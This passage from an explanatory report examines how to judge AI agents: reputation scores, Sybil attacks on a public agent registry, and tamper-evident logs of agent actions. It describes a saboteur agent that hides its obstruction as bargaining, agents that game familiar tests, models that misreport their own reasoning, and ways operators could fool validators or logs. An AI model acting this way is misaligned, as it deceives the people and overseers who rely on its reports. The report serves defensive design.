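| Role or relationship | Its operator belongs to the same hospital group |
| Witness reports | Ratings from other clinics |
| References the agent carries itself | Signed statements from its past customers |

When an agent carries its own references, the clinic doesn't have to find witnesses. A Verifiable Credential would be a natural format for these references today. However, the agent can choose which ones to show. The careless agent in the first table has two satisfied customers and would show only their references.

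### False names and fresh starts

In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out Sybil attacks, except under unrealistic conditions. For example, all participants would need roughly equal computing power, and the network would have to test them all at the same time. A better scoring formula therefore can't rule out these attacks by itself.

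Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick had used game theory to study whitewashing a year earlier. When new names are free, a newcomer may be a known cheat under a new name. Friedman and Resnick found that participants then do best to treat newcomers badly until they prove themselves, and that no other arrangement does much better. Honest newcomers are therefore treated badly even if nobody is cheating.

The beta formula gives an estimate of that burden. Suppose a marketplace changes it to (r + 1) / (r + s + 10), so that a newcomer starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The careless agent, now at 0.15, no longer gains from a new name. But an honest newcomer needs 26 flawless jobs to reach 0.75, compared with two under the original formula, and it has to get those jobs starting with the lowest score in the market.

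| Remedy | Effect on an attacker | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Start everyone near zero | A new name is worth less than most bad records | Many jobs at low pay, or no jobs |
| Charge for each identity | A thousand names cost a thousand fees | The same fee, before it has earned anything |
| Allow one name per verified company | Each new name requires a new company | It must reveal itself to an issuer, which may refuse it |
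| Accept reports only from paying customers | Fifty fake reports require fifty purchases | Slow progress in a market with few jobs |

Requiring a purchase is a fairly weak barrier because the attacker can buy from itself. Fifty orders at $48 through a marketplace that takes 5% would cost it $120 in commission.

EigenTrust gives newcomers a trust score of zero but reserves a fixed 10% of selections for them, so that they can build a record. Kamvar and colleagues point out that an attacker with thousands of names can fill this reserved share, so that it never needs a good record and honest newcomers are almost never chosen. They proposed making each new participant solve a puzzle that a computer cannot solve. This would not work in a market where the honest participants are also software, so the remaining options are fees, deposits and verified identities.

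### What a record predicts about a language model

A reputation system is supposed to encourage good conduct as well as predict it. People behave better when cheating would lose them future business. A language model has no business to lose, so an agent's reputation gives an incentive only to its operator, who chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides how much to test the agent.

An agent keeps the score attached to its name even if the operator replaces its model overnight. Suppose an agent has 100 good reports and no bad ones, then fails every job after a change of model. Under the plain beta formula, its score falls to 0.5 only after 100 failures. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it takes seven. But forgetting also discards useful evidence about agents that have not changed, so a marketplace would do better to discount the old reports once, when the model changes. It can do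 this only if the operator discloses the change. A new model can also improve an agent, in which case the old record understates how well the agent now performs.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of such a change. It presents Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn calculates scores with the beta formula and halves the weight of each report every three days. It also gives each score a confidence value, to distinguish an agent with no reports from a mediocre one.

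In simulations, some agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of them before the simulation ended, and the rest in longer runs. After detection, other agents mostly stopped using them, so the bad reports faded, the score drifted back towards neutral, and the cycle began again. A real change of model would usually be subtler. If an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 85%, it would be expected to fail about three of its next 20 jobs instead of one, and that difference could easily be chance.

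Chard and colleagues also found that a strict threshold for choosing partners can stop Cairn from detecting bad agents. They measured how well it detected agents that always gave wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher ratings. It scored only 0.07 when agents refused every partner below a threshold, because nobody used the low-rated agents and so nobody reported on them. In another test, some raters gave every other agent the worst possible rating. This did little damage until they approached half of all raters, when Cairn came to flag nearly all the honest agents.

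An agent's record is also specific to one kind of work. *MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010), a survey of older trust models, repeats the example of a doctor trusted to treat an illness but not to fly a plane. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of task, which also records how strictly the work was checked. In the paper's example, a $10 million financial program needs a security audit. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, checked by automated scanners. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed 85% of the audits. The security cards favour the second agent, although a single overall score would favour the first.

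The proposal is sensible but untested. Dividing a record into separate cards also leaves less evidence on each, which makes it even harder for newcomers to establish themselves.

Easy jobs can inflate a score within a single type of task too. Suppose a purchasing agent handles 50 orders of $10 correctly but gets two of four $2,000 orders wrong. The plain formula gives 53/56, or 0.95. If each report counts in proportion to the value of the order, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, the score is 0.52. Jøsang and Ismail also describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up through honest sales and by praising each other. However, price is only a rough guide to difficulty, because an expensive order may be easy to get right.

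Agents that run on the same model are likely to make similar mistakes. Staab and Muller note that experience with one member of a group can be evidence about the others, as with employees of the same company. A new agent that runs on a well-known model can therefore be judged partly by the record of other agents on that model, although its instructions and tools may matter as much as the model. Similar mistakes also make witness reports weaker evidence. If ten clinics' agents run on one model and all accept the same false recall notice, their ten good reports about the search agent provide little more evidence than one would.

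Software raters do solve one old problem, which is that people often don't leave ratings. Cairn can have a small language model rate every tool call automatically. In a trial on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a language model rated comments by 5,000 agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the points the agents had earned on the site (0.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but they agreed well with a second language model's ratings (0.85). Popularity on the site was evidently a poor substitute for quality, but the models' agreement does not establish that either was right, because two models can make the same mistakes.

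### Knowing the saboteur and outvoting it

An accurate score helps only if the agent that receives it uses it well. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five agents negotiated over a project with five open issues, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and disguised its objections as ordinary bargaining. Every game had at least seven deals that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents, who could have passed any of them without the saboteur's vote.

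The same five agents played 20 different games. After each game, every agent scored the others, and only these scores carried over to the next one. Some agents counted good and bad acts, and ordinary code applied the beta formula to the counts. Others applied five set measures or chose their own criteria. In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game. The best method depended on the model, but the beta formula was the most consistent.

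Yet knowing which agent was the saboteur did not significantly increase the number of deals unless the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The figures below are for Grok 4.1 Fast with beta scores, in games where one honest agent was a hard bargainer.

| What the honest agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 35.5% |
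| Scores and instructions for using them | 68.5% |
| The same instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| The same instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |

The 23-point gain over agents without scores was the largest in the study. To find its source, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. The rate was 66.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the scores differently rather than from forming better ones.

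Many failed games came close to a deal. An honest agent proposed terms that all four could accept, but a hard bargainer held out for more and voted against them, as did the saboteur. The hard bargainer usually knew which agent was the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases it noted in its reasoning that the saboteur's certain "no" made its own vote decisive.

The benefit also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed more accurate scores than Grok but gained at most 16 points, and the instructions made no significant difference to it. The main results cover only these two models, which are older and lighter than today's best. Two others, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached a deal in more than 94% of games without any scores, so scores could add little. A stronger agent might work out how to vote on its own, but an operator should test this.

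Honest agents ended up with beta scores of 0.75 to 0.80, but the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the models reported far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others. That gap was enough to rank the saboteur last in a closed group of five. In an open market, where newcomers start at 0.5, its score would have looked like a newcomer's.

### How much authority a record earns

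A principal can give an agent a little authority and extend it as the agent's record grows, rather than accept or reject the agent outright. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, explains which features of a task should determine how much trust it requires. If the result is easy to verify, as with a computer-checkable mathematical proof, almost any agent will do. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive supervision. An agent needs stricter limits when it takes irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than when it writes drafts. Tasks that reveal little about the principal are safer to give to a less trusted agent.

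Applied to the clinic, this might lead to limits such as these:

| Agent's record on similar purchases | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|
| None | Compare prices and reserve stock |
| 10 checked orders without a serious fault | Spend up to $200 on goods the clinic can return |
| 50 checked orders without a serious fault | Spend up to $2,000 on goods the clinic can return |
| Any record | Nothing that cannot be returned |

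The limits let a newcomer start at the lowest level, where a mistake does almost no harm. They would have to apply to one version of the agent, so an agent given a new model would drop back at least one level.

Chishti and colleagues would also use an agent's record to determine its access to data and tools, how closely somebody checks its work, and how much collateral it must deposit. An agent with little track record could deposit more collateral, and would lose some of it if it performed badly. Neither they nor Tomašev and colleagues tested their designs on working agents.

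*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a related system that one company has run since March 2026. A principal can give its agent a signed authorisation that includes a spending limit and a minimum trust score for anyone the agent deals with, which is 60 in the published example. This shows that software can apply such a threshold, but establishing that agents above 60 behave better than those below it would require comparing scores with later conduct.

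Graduated limits also give a dishonest operator a reason to be patient. It can behave well until its agent reaches the $2,000 level and then cheat, as the sellers of the painting tried to do. Cheating does not pay as long as

gain from cheating < chance of discovery × (deposit + value of future business)

Suppose supplier A offers the search firm $250 to repeat the false recall. The firm has a $500 deposit at stake and expects $1,500 in future profit from its reputation. If discovery were certain, it would lose $2,000 to gain $250 and should refuse. But the clinic received working filters and has no reason to investigate. If only one such falsehood in ten is discovered, the expected loss is $200, so the firm can expect to profit by accepting.

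## What a public reputation registry recorded in 2026

On 29 January 2026, a public registry of agents and their ratings opened on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy so that no single company controls it. Anyone can read the registry, and anyone can add a record for a small fee. Researchers could therefore observe what happens to agents' reputations when strangers can join and rate freely, which Kamvar, Chard and their colleagues had studied in simulations.

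The registry follows a standard called ERC-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025 to help agents from different organisations find and assess each other without an existing relationship. It has three parts:

| Registry | Stored on the blockchain | Who writes it | Usually kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, owner and payment address, and a link to a registration file | Anyone who pays the fee | The file, with the agent's name, description and service addresses |
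| Reputation | A number, up to two tags that name what it measures, and whether the rater has withdrawn it | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | Comments, task details and any proof of payment |
| Validation | A request to check some work, and a verdict from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner asks, and the validator it names answers | The work and the evidence |

### From registration to rating

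Suppose the search firm lists its agent on Base, a network built on Ethereum with lower fees.

1. The firm registers the agent and receives a token with the number 4205, which it owns and can transfer. The token links to a file with the address where the agent accepts tasks.
2. The clinic's purchasing agent finds the file and asks for the agent's average rating. The registry has no official score. It averages the ratings from whichever raters and tags the caller selects.
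3. The purchasing agent commissions a search and pays through x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the client sends the request again with a signed payment.
4. After the search, the purchasing agent submits a rating of 95 with the tag "quality". It can link to a file that contains a comment and the payment's transaction number, and store the file's hash.
5. The clinic can later withdraw the rating, which marks it but does not delete it. Anyone can attach a reply.

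The fourth step does not depend on the third, so someone who had never used the search agent could submit the same rating from any wallet (the account that holds a user's money and signs transactions). Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 80 with a comment that praises the standard but does not mention any work by the agent. Quicknode also marks a perfect rating of 100 as having a linked file that does not match its stored hash.

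### What the registries held by May

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, fees and x402 payments. They could not study validation because the validation registry was not running on any of the three networks.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
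|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. The same sentence about a trading agent described 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC. Some bulk registration was innocent, though. A platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate owners.

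The shares with a declared service do not measure how many of those services worked. The tracking site ASPERN contacted 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November and got a successful response from 279.

Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the BSC and Base ratings of the 159 agents rated on both networks. If the ratings measured quality, agents rated highly on one network would tend to be rated highly on the other.

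### How the study flagged coordinated raters

A new wallet needs money for fees before it can submit a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each rater's wallet and grouped raters whose money came from the same source, including across networks. They treated a shared source as a sign of a Sybil attack.

This method can flag honest people, because customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from the exchange's wallet, and a platform may give each new user a few cents for fees. The researchers excluded sources that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they do not describe excluding exchanges. They also removed every rating by a flagged rater, including any honest ones. The method can also miss cheats, who could fund each wallet through a different exchange.

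In some cases, the raters' behaviour strengthens the evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the network's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again.

The purpose of the flagged ratings is less clear. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC. The 20 BSC wallets mostly gave a score of 70, which is an odd choice if they meant to promote the agents. Some of this activity may have been automated testing or an attempt to make the registry look busy, and in either case the ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the agents' work.

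### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the average rating met four conditions, and it failed them all.

**The values must be comparable.** The registry accepts almost any number because its designers wanted developers to be able to record many kinds of measurement. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 560 can stand for a response time of 560 milliseconds or for revenue of $560. Selecting a single tag does not fix this, because raters on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100.

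**One extreme rating must not decide the score.** If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can move the average to any target *τ* if its value is

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero, and the registry would have accepted it. Limiting values to between 0 and 100 prevents this but still leaves the average easy to raise. The number of perfect ratings needed is then

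k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect ones to reach 90. In the data, the median agent needed only one.

**Ratings must reflect real dealings.** At least 98.7% of ratings on each network had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had sent anyone the type of payment x402 uses. The others may have used a free service or paid another way, so their ratings were not necessarily invented. Nobody verifies the declared proofs, so they were no better a guide to which ratings were real. On Base, flagged raters wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a proof of payment and the same share of those without any evidence.

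**Manipulation must cost more than it earns.** The median fee for submitting one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. One perfect rating is enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 if the relying party averages everyone's ratings. The fee does not buy a payment receipt or a place on a list of trusted raters. The 50 fake reports that improved the careless search agent's beta score would cost about 14 cents on Base. One wallet could submit them all, because the registry does not limit repeat ratings. One rater on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

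The designers did not intend anyone to rely on the plain average. The registry requires callers to list the raters they want to include, and under the standard, other services are expected to assess those raters. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

### Ratings tied to payments

The registry could accept a rating only after checking that the rater had paid the agent. This would protect agents from smears better than it would protect customers from false praise, because an attacker would have to pay the agent it wanted to harm, while a dishonest operator could still buy from its own agent.

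The check is also difficult because several agents can share a payment address, and marketplaces often hold buyers' money in a common escrow account until the work is done. Of the 669 Base ratings that gave an x402 payment number, 668 led to the escrow account of a single marketplace. The payment alone did not show which agent had earned the money, so a reliable check would need a record that connects the payment to the job.

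Supplier B never hired the search agent, so a payment rule would also stop B from giving it a bad rating, which the current rules allow. B could only reply to the clinic's good rating, and replies do not change the average.

### Deposits that can be forfeited

Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters could put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating. The draft standard *ERC-8259* would instead require agents to put up collateral, and would combine this with attestations from trusted issuers and scores for behaviour.

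With either deposit, somebody must decide who was at fault. That is feasible when a calculation has one right answer, but much harder when the parties dispute whether a search report was careful enough. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004*, who runs a service that judges proposed actions, argues that nobody can objectively penalise a single judgement and that such services should publish their track records instead.

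A team in the same thread describes a scheme that allows 24 hours for challenges, or up to 48 when the network is busy, but the clinic would probably not discover within two days that the recall was false. Deposits could also discourage honest raters, who gain nothing from leaving a rating and would risk losing money.

### Independent validation

The validation registry would record checks of the work itself. *What is ERC-8004?* (Uttam Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, describes several methods. A validator can repeat the task, and it loses a deposit if it reports dishonestly. It can also check a hardware attestation, or a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output.

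Any of these methods could have missed the false recall. A validator that repeated the search would find the same claim on supplier A's page and might well confirm the report. An attestation or a proof would show only that the right software had processed the page. Validation is better suited to tasks with a testable result, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

The agent's owner also chooses the validator and which work to submit, so the owner can pick a lenient validator and an easy job. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random and having others cross-check their verdicts. They also warn that agents can learn to pass familiar tests without being competent, so the tests have to keep changing.

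### Weighting the raters

A relying party can choose to count only raters it has reason to trust. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, capping each rater's influence and treating wallets with a common funder as one rater. These changes would stop the cheapest attacks. For instance, an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to move a median to an arbitrary value.

The main obstacle is a shortage of ratings. By the start of December, ASPERN had counted 236,802 rated agents across many networks, and 217,859 of them had only one rater. With a single rating, the median is the same as the average. Ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings.

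Weighting also reduces raters' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that relying parties can select trusted raters only if those raters are identifiable on the public ledger. If the clinic became a known rater, its competitors could see which agents it hired.

### What a determined cheat could still do

Even with all four repairs, the owner of a careless search agent could buy an established identity, because the token keeps its ratings when it is transferred. The transfer would be public, so a cautious customer could disregard earlier ratings. But the seller could instead hand over the private key to the wallet holding the token, and the ledger would show no transfer.

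The owner could also fund wallets from unrelated sources, have each one buy real searches over several months, and submit only the best work for validation. This would take far more time and money than a 14-cent attack. That may protect small jobs, and most jobs on the registry seem to be small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total. The repairs would be a much weaker deterrent if the prize were a $250,000 contract.

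### Changes to the standard

In an earlier draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. A later draft from Ethereum kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to that draft, authorisation only partly prevents spam. An agent could still authorise fake customers, but strangers could not post false bad ratings. The deployed version dropped both the authorisation rule and the score range.

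In September 2026 Uttam Singh said the standard was still a draft. Any address could rate any agent except its own, with no payment required. The official release left out the validation registry, which its designers had withdrawn for further work. Some developers have made their own repairs. One modified version of the registry limits ratings to between 0 and 100, but this helps only the people who use it.

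### Marketplaces with an operator

On a conventional marketplace, one company controls the reviews. It can verify each seller's legal identity, accept reviews only from buyers, delete fakes and refund customers. It can also delete honest reviews or favour sellers that pay it more, and a seller that leaves usually cannot take its record with it. Ratings can be uninformative even when a company controls them. On eBay, for example, almost all ratings were positive.

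The Agent Commerce Protocol, the marketplace behind the 668 escrow payments, combines a public ledger with some of these protections. It holds the buyer's payment while the agent works, and an evaluator may check the result. The protocol then pays the agent, minus fees, if the job succeeds, or refunds the buyer if the job fails or runs out of time.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure fraud on curated marketplaces, so their results do not show how much safer those marketplaces are. For a $1,920 order, the clinic would still do better using a marketplace that verifies sellers and handles disputes than relying on an average from the open registry. An operator could also investigate a complaint from supplier B if someone had kept a reliable record of what the search agent read and reported.

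## Records that show if they have been altered

The search firm would naturally keep that record, because its software fetched supplier A's page and sent the report. But the firm is also a party to the dispute, and its administrators can edit an ordinary log file without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent one. Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could keep such logs of their actions, and how to link each action to a person's approval.

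### What to record

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log in which each entry covers one action and has eight fields. For the filter purchase, the fields might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | The model asks to buy 40 filters from A for $1,920 |
| Policy check | The spending rule, its version and the verdict "allow" |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the text they saw |
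| Execution | The exact order the harness sent |
| Effects | A's confirmation, or an error |
| Context | Hashes of the sources the agent used, including the search report |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | Who asked the agent to act, and the limits of its authority |

Each entry also has a timestamp, a sequence number and the identity of the program that recorded it. An operator should add the model's version, since a provider can replace a hosted model without a change to the agent's code.

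In *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, Mih (2026) proposes also recording actions that a policy blocked, because a log of only successful actions can't show that the safeguards ever worked. His format records sending a request separately from observing its result. If the connection failed just after an agent sent an order, the log would show an attempted purchase rather than a completed one.

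Many developers already collect some of this information with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation's start and end times, its details and the span that started it. One span could cover the whole filter order, with smaller spans for each model call, the request to the search agent and the purchase. If the purchasing agent sends the trace's number with its request, the search firm can add its own spans to the same trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that such tools help an honest operator find faults but do not stop an operator from rewriting the records.

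### Chaining entries together

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones. If H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two texts, the search firm computes

h₁ = H(start value ‖ entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

and so on. It stores each hash beside its entry. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a checking program recomputes the hashes from the beginning and reports the first one that does not match.

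Suppose entry 2 contains the firm's copy of A's page, and an administrator later removes the recall claim from it. This changes h₂, so it no longer fits h₃. But the administrator can recompute h₂ and every later hash within seconds, and the altered chain will then pass the check. Someone outside the firm therefore needs a copy of one of the original hashes. For example, the firm could send its latest hash to the purchasing agent with each report.

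Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and forged histories on a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because there was no later hash to check it against. It detected none of ten internally consistent forged histories. The researchers detected all ten by comparing them with hashes they had published earlier on a blockchain.

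### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check one old entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor may have to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. For a log of eight entries:

1. The log operator hashes each entry, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. It does the same with these four, which gives h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈.
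4. It hashes the last two together to get a single hash, the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor computes h₃ from the entry and then

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If the result matches the root the operator published earlier, entry 3 was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since. The auditor learns nothing about the other entries except a few hashes.

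This is called an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of one million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order, with additions only at the end.

Tamper-evident logging takes little computation, and the delay it adds is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the program was closing a batch and signing its root. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its chained log took 93 times as long as adding entries to a simple list,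 but recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports over 130,000 entries per second with less than 5 MB of memory.

Publishing the roots can be more expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate, from measured usage and assumed prices, that publishing a root after every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum's main network, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less, but leave a larger number of recent entries unprotected until the next root is published.

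### Public logs and witnesses

The largest use of Merkle trees for this purpose is Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate links its public key to its domain. Browsers accept certificates from many issuers, and a careless or hacked issuer could give an impostor a certificate for the clinic's domain. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers submit certificates to public append-only logs, and major browsers reject certificates that lack signed evidence of submission. The clinic can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. *Right to History* (2026) notes that the system now protects billions of certificates.

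A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees, one with the false certificate for browsers and one without it for the clinic. Each tree would pass every check on its own. To prevent such a split view, some newer logs use witnesses, independent organisations that remember the last root they saw. A witness signs a new root only after a consistency proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

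### Signed statements with receipts

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF project, extends this approach from certificates to signed statements of any kind. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure, which would work as follows for the search firm's report.

1. The firm signs the report, or only its hash if the report is confidential.
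2. It sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which verifies the signature and applies its published rules for registration.
3. The service adds the statement to its append-only log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the service's signature.
5. The firm attaches the receipt to the report, and the purchasing agent can check it without contacting the service.

Birkholz and colleagues say that a registered statement may be false. Registration shows who made the statement and prevents them from quietly withdrawing or replacing it later.

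The main SCITT standards are now in place. The IETF has published the architecture. According to slides from an IETF (2026) meeting in July, the receipt format was published on 30 June and a format for signing hashes on 13 July. At the time of the meeting, the interface for submitting statements had been approved but not yet published. Seven groups had also tested whether their programs produced the same hashes from the same records, and one discovered that it had to hash the raw bytes of an identifier rather than its written form.

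Standards for agents' records are less settled. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) covers the decision to allow an action, while Mih's draft covers what happened afterwards. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) says only that a receipt shows what an agent "was recorded as doing". Mih updated his draft in November, but it is still an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. In July he suggested that agent records should go to a separate group, AUDIT, once the IETF sets it up.

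### Missing and false entries

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete. If the search firm's software fetches a page without sending an entry to the recorder, the log will have no trace of it. Sequence numbers can reveal that an entry was deleted, but not that an event was never recorded. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers may register only some of their statements, and advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt. The purchasing agent could apply this rule to reports it receives, but not to pages the search agent read and left out.

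An entry can also be false from the start. The firm could log an invented page, or an intruder could take over the recorder and write false entries. The Merkle tree would preserve these just as it preserves true ones. Several remedies reduce these problems, but none covers every case.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides sign a record of each exchange | Changing or denying the exchange later | The two sides can collude, or one can refuse to sign |
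| Independent witnesses sign each root | Showing different logs to different readers | Missing and false entries |
| The tool's provider keeps its own log | Hiding a call to that tool | Actions that use no outside tool, and false entries by the provider |
| Attested hardware runs the recorder | Altering the recording program | Actions that bypass the hardware, and stolen hardware keys |

Kroehl's MolTrust already uses records that both parties sign, and publishes their Merkle roots on Base. At the July IETF meeting, engineers from Microsoft and Arm proposed a SCITT statement with several signatures, and the service would have to verify all of them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) separates the operator that signs the records from the independent custodian that keeps the log.

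For attested logging, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every tool call through a gateway on protected hardware that could prove it was running the published recording program, but they have not built this. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a similar combination of hardware attestation and SCITT receipts.

### If supplier A denies the claim

Suppose supplier B learns of the false recall and complains. By then supplier A has removed the sentence from its page and denies ever publishing it. The search firm produces its stored copy and an inclusion proof linking that copy to a root that a witness signed on the afternoon of the order.

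This shows that the firm had the text before the dispute began, but not that the text came from A. The firm's model might have invented the recall, and the firm might have logged it as A's words. The encrypted connection to A's website doesn't prove where the text came from either, because both ends share the keys that protect the page, so the firm could have produced a convincing recording by itself.

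| Further evidence | What A could still reply |
|---|---|
| A web archive saved the same text that day | An intruder changed our page |
| An attested program received the text from A's server | An intruder changed our page |
| A signed the page | Somebody stole our key |

A's signature would be the strongest evidence, but a supplier that plans to lie has no reason to offer one. A marketplace could require every seller to sign its product pages and register them with a transparency service. On the open web, the best substitute is probably a set of matching records from parties unconnected to the search firm.

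An archived copy without the recall claim would not prove that A never made the claim. Websites can send one page to people and another to agents, so A might have shown the claim only to agents. This is another kind of split view, and witnesses for the search firm's log would not detect it, because they never visit A's website.

### The model's own explanation

The purchasing agent's log might also contain the model's written reasoning, for example "B's filter is under recall, so A is the safer choice." A sound log can show that the model wrote this sentence before the purchase, but an investigator would still have to rerun the task without the recall claim to test whether it caused the choice.

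A model's account of its own choices can be wrong. In 2026 tests by Schuster and colleagues, models sometimes misstated which sources they favoured, although these statements were direct answers rather than logged reasoning.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log entirely. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may expose private information, and that providers may forbid customers to store it. Mih's format stores only a hash of the reasoning, so an operator that keeps the text elsewhere can later prove that it hasn't changed. Storing a hash seems the better choice for expensive or dangerous actions, provided the log labels the text as something the model wrote and not as the reason for the action.

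### Privacy and deletion

A permanent log conflicts with the need to delete personal information. The usual solution is to put only hashes in the log and keep the contents in a separate encrypted store. Each hash should also cover a secret random number, as in selectively disclosable credentials, so that nobody can guess a short text from its hash. Kroehl proposes keyed commitments, which also prevent such guessing, to combine permanent verification with a right to erasure.

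Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. The program derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. But a court that obtained a batch key could read the whole batch.

The same design complicates deletion. Destroying an entry's key has no effect while the operator has the batch key, because the program can recompute the entry's key from it. Anyone with the master secret can likewise recompute the batch key. Independent random keys would make single entries easier to delete, but the operator would have to store and protect many more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law.

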